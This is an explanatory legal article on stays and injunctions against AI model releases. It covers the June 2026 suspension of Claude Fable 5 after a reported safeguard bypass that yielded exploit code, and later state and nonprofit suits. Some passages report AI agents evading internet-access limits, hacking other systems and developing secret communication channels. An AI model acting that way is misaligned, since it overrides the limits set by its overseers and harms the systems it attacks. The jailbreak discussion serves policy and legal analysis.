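# Legal stays on AI model release triggered by outside safety challenges

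## What a stay on release is

A stay on an AI model's release is a legal suspension of the launch while a court or an official decides a dispute about the model. Stays are used in many fields, and in some a private party can trigger one by objecting to a rival's drug or to the award of a government contract. As of late 2026, no statute appears to let an outsider halt the release of a frontier model merely by filing a safety objection. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws and bills define them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

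Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a new model to the public. An outside laboratory with early access reports that a short series of ordinary prompts gets the model to write working attack code for industrial control systems, and that the developer's filters miss it. The developer's staff think the laboratory has overrated the danger. A proper fix would take a month. The developer can launch while the two sides argue or wait until someone neutral has reviewed the evidence, and at present it makes that choice almost alone. The laboratory is a challenger, a term that also covers rivals, campaign groups, users and state officials who might raise a safety objection from outside.

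There is little public record of what developers do with such reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, covers 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers rated 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and tied to the finding. They also looked for policy responses to a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and found some uptake for 40 and binding action in one case. The 86% figure probably overstates how often developers did nothing, because a company that fixed a flaw without announcing it would count as not having responded. The figures are better evidence that outsiders rarely have any legal power over the outcome.

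Many flaws never lead to a dispute. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, pointed out that independent researchers lacked legal protection for their testing and had no shared system for reporting their findings. Many researchers therefore kept quiet, or told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

### Stays, injunctions and other ways to hold up a launch

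The Supreme Court explained the difference between a stay and an injunction in *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 deportation case reproduced on FindLaw. An injunction orders a person to do something or not to do it, while a stay suspends the source of someone's authority to act. Jean Marc Nken asked the court to temporarily suspend his removal order, without which officials had no power to deport him. A stay can have the same practical effect as an injunction, as the Court acknowledged, but it requires an existing source of authority to suspend.

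That matters for AI because an American developer does not generally need approval to release a model, so there is no order or permit for a court to stay in the Court's strict sense. To change this, a legislature could require approval, which a challenge would then suspend, or provide that a challenge suspends the release itself.

A law providing for stays on release would also have to choose whether they are automatic or discretionary by default. An automatic stay takes effect when someone takes a specified step, such as filing a petition, before anyone judges the merits. A discretionary stay takes effect only if an official or a court grants it after weighing the case. American deportation law has used both. Until 1996, serving a petition for review stopped most deportations unless the court directed otherwise. Congress then reversed the rule, so a petition now stops a deportation only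 if the court orders it. The reason for the old default was that courts could not review the case of someone who had already left the country, so deportation ended the dispute for good. Congress lifted that bar in the same act. An automatic stay is easiest to defend when the act it stops would make a later ruling useless. Whether releasing a model would do that depends on the form of the release.

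A preliminary injunction, which forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case, can block a product that a regulator has already cleared. In August 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Hetero Labs' generic version of Nuedexta, a neurological drug. Hetero signalled that it would launch the drug on or after 10 July 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Affirms Ruling Blocking Generic Nuedexta* (2026). Otsuka, which sells the branded drug, sued over its patent and had obtained a preliminary injunction by 23 July.

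The FDA approval that Hetero needed is a licence requirement, which means nobody may sell the product until an authority agrees, whether or not anyone has objected. A fixed waiting period also applies without an objection, but it ends after a set time. Companies planning a large merger in the United States, for example, must notify the antitrust agencies and then usually wait 30 days before they close the deal. A recall comes after release, as when a carmaker calls back vehicles with faulty airbags. A company may also pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, which prompted the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A voluntary pause can be quicker than any of the legal measures, but the company decides when it ends.

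### Six settings

Stays differ widely between fields, but six settings are enough to describe any of them: who may trigger the stay, what they must show, whether it is automatic, how long it lasts, who can override it, and who pays if the challenge fails. An override is a power to proceed despite the stay, usually for reasons of urgency or public interest. These settings describe both the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the automatic stays in drug patent and government contract disputes. They also describe injunctions, as a comparison of the Nuedexta case with the old deportation rule shows.

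| Setting | Otsuka's injunction against Hetero | Deportation stay before 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | The patent holder, by suing and asking for the order | Most people under a deportation order, by serving a petition |
| What they must show | Four things, including likely success in the case | Nothing beyond the petition |
| Automatic? | No | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Until the court decides the case or lifts the order | Until the court decides the petition |
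| Who can override it | The trial judge or an appeals court | The reviewing court |
| Who pays if the challenge fails | Otsuka, up to the amount of its bond | The government carries the cost of the delay |

The effect of each setting depends on the others. An automatic stay that lasts three days and costs the challenger a forfeited deposit is a mild measure. One that lasts a year and costs nothing to start gives every challenger considerable hold-up value, which is what a challenger can extract because delay is costly, whatever the merit of the challenge. A rival with a weak objection could file it and offer to withdraw it for a price.

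Duration may be the feature of a stay that is hardest to apply to AI. When the appeals court ruled on the Nuedexta injunction on 1 July 2026, the order had been in force for more than eleven months and the patent had about six weeks left to run. The interim order had in practice settled most of the dispute. A frontier model can be superseded in less time than that order had been in force.

### The four-part test and the bond

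With no stay to invoke, the laboratory in the opening example would have to ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. It would first need a legal claim, because a dangerous flaw is not one in itself: the laboratory must point to a law that the launch would break and show that it is entitled to sue over the breach. It then faces the test that the Supreme Court applied in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), on Justia. The party asking must establish that

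1. it is likely to succeed on the merits,
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order,
3. the balance of hardships tips in its favour, and
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The factors for a discretionary stay in *Nken* are almost the same.

In *Winter*, conservation groups concerned about sonar's effect on whales argued that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before a series of training exercises off southern California. The lower courts restricted the Navy's use of sonar while the case was pending. The Navy contested two of the restrictions, which required it to shut sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce power under certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court struck out both. It held that irreparable harm must be likely, and that the lower courts were wrong to accept a mere "possibility" of it.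 It also held that even proven harm to the animals would not have justified the two restrictions, because the public interest in realistic training against submarines plainly outweighed it.

Much of this would count against an AI challenger. A 3% chance of a very grave outcome is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so a challenger worried about a rare catastrophe is at a disadvantage. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim could make up for a lower likelihood of harm, which would suit such cases better. The harm must also fall on the party asking for relief. The conservation groups met this requirement with sworn statements that they watched, studied and photographed the animals, but a testing laboratory would have a harder time identifying an injury of its own. The Court's deference to senior officers would also hurt the challenger if the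 government argued in court that the country needed the model.

One passage in *Winter* does help the challenger. The Court considered it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects. A new frontier model is arguably much closer to a new activity of that kind.

A preliminary injunction may also come too late, because it requires notice to the other side and a contested hearing can easily take more than a week to arrange. In the meantime, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026). The judge may do so without notice if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable injury. Such an order lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends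 it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer term. Otsuka obtained a restraining order first and the injunction after it.

Under Rule 65(c), the party asking for the order must give security, normally a bond, in an amount the court thinks proper to cover the losses of anyone wrongly restrained. *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) explains that without a bond, the restrained company generally has no claim for damages. Even with one, it must prove its losses. Challengers seldom deposit the full sum. Instead, they pay a surety company an annual premium, a small percentage of the bond's face value, and often put up collateral if the bond is large. In a 2006 dispute over a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix, the court set the bond at $400 million, though the generic maker had asked for $4 billion. Even at a 1% premium, a $400 million bond costs $4 million a year,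 which is affordable for a drug company but not for most evaluators.

Whether a court would excuse a nonprofit laboratory from posting a bond depends heavily on where the laboratory sues. The trial judge in the Nuedexta case waived Otsuka's bond because he thought Hetero's losses were speculative and feared that a multi-million-dollar bond would deter people from going to court. In *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (2026), the Federal Circuit upheld the injunction but set the waiver aside, applying the law of the Third Circuit, the regional appeals court whose territory includes Delaware and New Jersey. The Third Circuit has never excused a bond where the injunction stops "commercial, money-making activities", which would include launching a paid AI model. It recognises narrow exceptions, such as for suits that enforce public interests under comprehensive federal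 health and welfare statutes, but an AI challenger would first need such a statute to sue under. The Seventh Circuit has held that nonprofits get no blanket exemption even when they act in the public interest, according to LexPlug's *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service Case Brief*. Other circuits leave the amount to the trial judge, who may set it at zero. The rule exempts the federal government from giving security but not the states, so a state attorney general who brought the same challenge in federal court could not count on an exemption.

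### What "release" covers, and what can be undone

Release means making a model available outside the developer, through a product, a programming interface or published weights (the model's numerical parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it). It seldom happens all at once. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers can choose among gradual, gated and hosted access, and that different levels of risk may call for different choices. They also describe halting deployment and recalling a model from the market as steps for a developer to take when the remaining risk is unacceptable.

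A limited preview is the easiest form of release to reverse, because the developer knows who has access and can cut it off, and few people have yet built anything on the model. The developer can also reverse general access through its own servers by switching the model off for everybody, but customers' products would stop working, and whatever users had already made with the model, including any attack code, would remain. In a lawsuit, the main argument over irreparable harm would be about this reversibility. In *Nken* the Court refused to treat deportation as irreparable in itself, because the government can bring back a person who later wins. A developer would likewise say that it can withdraw a hosted model if it loses the case. The challenger would answer that withdrawal does nothing for people the model has already harmed.

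Once other people have copied published weights, the developer cannot recall them, and a court can do little more. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents, and others who act in concert with them and have notice of the order. It does not bind someone abroad who has already downloaded the model. Safeguards inside the model do not solve the problem either. Ziosi and colleagues report that current techniques for removing dangerous capabilities suppress them in most situations, but that determined users can restore them with further training. A stay on published weights therefore achieves very little unless it comes before release, which makes the argument for an automatic stay stronger than it is for a hosted model.

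Internal use is not release under this definition, so a stay on release would not restrict it, which leaves a large gap. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so. *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, a Turkish report from TRT Haber that relays an account by the American outlet Axios based on unnamed sources, states that both companies have models far more advanced than any they have released, and that people inside them are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Internal use is reversible in that a developer can stop it at any time, but a challenger can hardly object to a use it has no way of discovering.

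## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced the American developer Anthropic to take its frontier model Claude Fable 5 off the market after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Amazon had no legal power to stop the model, but its chief executive took the findings to senior officials, and the Commerce Department then used export-control law against the model. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, so the order was closer to a recall than to a stay on release. It is nevertheless the nearest thing so far to a legal halt that began with an outsider's safety challenge.

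### From launch to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release.

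Amazon's findings reached the administration on Thursday 11 June. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Amazon had reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Accounts of the next day conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also cites a source on Anthropic's side who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to take the model down and had not heard before then about a threat to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls with officials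 that the bypass was narrow, and the model stayed online.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, in any location, access to either model. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

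More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal software company called Legion, sued the government. Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

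### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic. By its account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

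This is a good argument that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But officials seem to have worried about what else the same technique might have unlocked in a model far better at hacking than Haiku, and the tests are weaker evidence about that. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and no capability unique to Mythos. However, the company ran these tests itself, and its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code.

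The government's side has come mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with the company. A better filter would address Sacks's complaint, but it would only partly address the worry about foreign users and would not harden the government's systems.

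Amazon has said little. A spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was acting partly as an informal adviser to the government.

Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement would be significant because the Commerce Department had issued the order, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

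News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that the head of red-teaming at the UK institute had spoken of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would defeat its safeguards across a wide range of tasks. That would be a more serious finding than Amazon's. But the article gets the date of Fable 5's return wrong, and Anthropic maintains that no tester had found such a method. The bypass that Amazon reported looks minor on the present evidence, though no one without a stake in the dispute appears to have published a test of it.

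Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, its main cloud provider and a competitor. IBTimes UK puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. Anthropic has also committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's services over a decade. Amazon therefore stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and supplier but to gain as a competitor. Nothing public shows that rivalry drove the report. A law that let outsiders halt a release would still need to specify whether a company in Amazon's position could use it.

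### The legal power

Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical information from leaving the country. The Commerce Department can also treat a transfer to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Steptoe cites this rule as the reason nationality drove the shutdown.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreign national in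 the world.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, though that risk does not readily explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

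More basically, using a hosted model may not be an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

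The department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own systems on large numbers of its answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the article argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

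Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the order more plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of Fable 5's answers about attacking software might qualify. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

Anthropic received very little of the process a company might expect before an order of this size. It had at most a day's informal warning and no hearing before the order took effect. Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no supporting facts, and Anthropic says officials described the evidence only orally. He explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs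 on top AI models*. The requirement would last "until further notice".

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on these gaps. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem first, what criteria he would use to lift the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's public notice process for emerging technologies. A clause in one bill in Congress would rule out using other powers in this way.

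The lack of published reasons mattered more because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In February and March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In the resulting litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

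Punishment cannot fully explain the government's conduct that month, although some observers saw the export order as another round of it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to preview its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, before their wider release.

### The order on the six settings

| Setting | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | Only the Commerce Department, although Amazon's report prompted it to act |
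| What they must show | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no neutral body checking this beforehand |
| Automatic? | No. Officials chose to issue it, and it took effect at once |
| How long it lasts | Until further notice; in the event, 18 days |
| Who can override it | The Commerce Department, by granting a licence or withdrawing the order, or a court |
| Who pays if the challenge fails | Anthropic and its customers carry the cost of the delay |

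Amazon posted no bond and did not have to prove anything in court, so its challenge was far easier to bring than Otsuka's patent suit against Hetero. But Amazon could not have ended the halt by withdrawing its report. The government had the leverage over Anthropic, because it alone could decide what Anthropic had to do to get the model back. A private challenger with an automatic stay would have that leverage itself.

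### What Anthropic changed to get the model back

Anthropic never conceded that the bypass was serious, but during the suspension it trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous cybersecurity work and block it. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. When a classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and within days of Fable 5's return some users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks.

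The fix addresses one reported technique. Anthropic expects people to find others because it thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. On 12 June, it argued that a standard allowing a recall over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. If patching the reported example is enough to end a halt, a new report can trigger another soon afterwards.

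Anthropic's proposed way out is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do,
2. breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for,
3. ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and
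4. discoverability, or how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. The outline Anthropic published on 30 June has no formula for combining the scores and no threshold at which a government should step in. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A scale like this could give an official a firmer basis for a ruling than competing descriptions of the same demonstration, but it would grade the models of the companies writing it.

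The third change, largely unrelated to the bypass, concerned cooperation with the government. Anthropic promised to give government testers wider access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before broad release. It also offered the testers technical staff and computing power, and promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

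Anthropic may have offered part of this to get the halt lifted, but it might have offered much of it anyway. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic was willing to sue the government, and was already doing so over the supply chain designation, but it had good reason to negotiate over the suspension. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Its two best models were off the market with no return date. It could also offer the government a new classifier, which its engineers could build in two weeks.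 The government was under pressure too, as Rozenshtein points out, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A rival with an automatic stay would not face such pressure to settle, so the case is of limited use for analyzing settlement in general.

Nor can it show how a challenger would fare without a chief executive who could take its findings directly to the Treasury Secretary.

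Legion's lawsuit might have settled whether the Commerce Department may treat the use of a hosted model as an export, but no court ruled on the question. Legion had asked for a preliminary injunction against the order. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then dropped its claims.

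## Lawsuits asking courts to stop new models

Legion sued to get a model back, but in the autumn of 2026 other plaintiffs asked state courts to bar developers from building new models. Florida asked for such an order in September, eight other states in October and four nonprofits in November. No court appears to have granted one by the end of November. These plaintiffs want to restrict development itself, whereas a stay on release would still let a developer train a model and use it internally.

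### Florida

On 1 June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County. State officials had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive, as defendants. The legal grounds include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, design defect and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but the federal judge sent it back.

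On 28 September, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six orders he wants. One would stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". The other five concern the existing ChatGPT, including orders that would keep minors in Florida off the service and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe it is.

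Much of Uthmeier's evidence concerns OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) mentions the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. Uthmeier also quoted OpenAI's leaders and argued that they had in effect endorsed the injunction by asking the government to "tie them to the mast".

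Three days before the motion, OpenAI said it was keeping training of its most capable models paused because an agent had got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. A spokesman responded to the motion by saying that training would resume only with additional safeguards and that the company wanted industry-wide rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the motion was still pending in mid-November. More than six weeks had passed since Uthmeier filed it, compared with 18 days for the entire Fable 5 suspension.

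### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety, in breach of consumer protection law, and of creating a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

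Most of the attorneys general's evidence is about harm to users. They describe a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan shootings, and cite wrongful-death cases brought by families, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a passage that Kansas's attorney general added on agents that had hacked other companies and developed secret ways to communicate.

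The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to a Reuters account in Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). None of the eight states appears to have asked for a temporary injunction. If none has, a court could impose the bar only at the end of cases that may take years, and OpenAI will have released many more models by then.

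### Four nonprofits

On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200). They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Existing chatbots would stay available (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*).

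The nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct goes against California's public policy of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would help them with the Hugging Face breach, which no human at OpenAI ordered.

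| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI | Five developers |
| Main legal ground | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Consumer protection law and public nuisance | Unfair competition |
| Order sought on new models | None without independent safeguards and approval | No self-improving models unless aligned with human values | None more capable than the company's current best |
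| When it would apply | While the case runs | Apparently only after judgment | Immediately |
| Status in November 2026 | Motion pending | No ruling reported | No ruling reported |

### The injunction tests in state court

State courts do not have to use the four-part test from *Winter*, and their rules may be easier on the plaintiffs. Florida's ordinary test is close to the federal one, but Uthmeier argues that under the state's trade practices act he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, by proving that he is likely to win. If the judge agrees, Uthmeier will not have to prove irreparable harm separately. Florida's procedural rules also let a judge waive the bond when the state requests the order.

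California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, much as on the sliding scale Justice Ginsburg preferred in *Winter*. However, California requires private plaintiffs to post security when they win a preliminary injunction, and five leading AI companies would lose far more from even a month's freeze than four nonprofits could cover. A judge could set a low amount, but the companies would certainly contest it.

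The plaintiffs also have to show that they are likely to win, and Florida's weak point is that the order it seeks is only loosely connected to the wrong it alleges. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT, a court can order it to stop making the misleading claims. But the trade practices act covers advertising, offering or providing goods and services, and training a model that no customer can use yet does not obviously qualify. The public nuisance claim fits a ban on development better, but Uthmeier's argument for a lighter burden comes from the trade practices act. The eight states have a similar problem, because their complaints are mostly about a chatbot's effect on young users, while the order they seek is about self-improving models.

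The nonprofits' theory does cover development, but courts would have to stretch the law further to accept it. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the case for them, said in a press release carried by Orlando Advocate that companies may not develop and release products they know to be "unsafe in any respect". That is too broad to be right, since makers of cars and medicines sell products with known dangers. A narrower version has some support. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it could poison children. But public prosecutors had brought that case, and the harm had already happened on a large scale. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. Courts are generally even more reluctant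 to stop a nuisance that has not yet happened.

California judges may also decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to set complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. A freeze on five of the country's leading AI developers could easily fall into this category. The companies can also argue that the public interest weighs against a freeze, because Chinese developers and American rivals outside the case would carry on.

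### Who may sue

A state attorney general can enforce consumer protection law on the public's behalf without having lost anything. The nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law they must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

The state's voters added this requirement in 2004. Until then, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers had sued large numbers of small businesses, such as car repair shops and restaurants, over minor violations and then offered to settle. The businesses had a strong incentive to accept, because settling for a few thousand dollars cost less than winning in court.

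The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. That wording follows the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that such spending can count as lost money if the organisation was pursuing its existing mission and the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

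Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online, can probably make this argument more easily than the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance exists to work on AI risk, so it will find it hard to show that AI risk took it away from its planned work. The case needs only one plaintiff with standing, though, and standing seems less of an obstacle than the merits.

The right to sue would be harder to establish in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain that right simply by spending money to oppose something. State courts can be more generous, which is a good reason for a campaign group to choose San Francisco Superior Court.

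### Whether the developers' warnings prove imminent harm

All three sets of plaintiffs allege specific incidents, and Florida and the nonprofits also rely heavily on what AI executives have said about their own technology. Such statements are usually admissible against the company whose leaders made them, but they are less useful for showing that a particular harm is imminent.

Dario Amodei has estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", without tying the estimate to any one model, company or year. Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's 10 November filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so a judge might discount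 this one.

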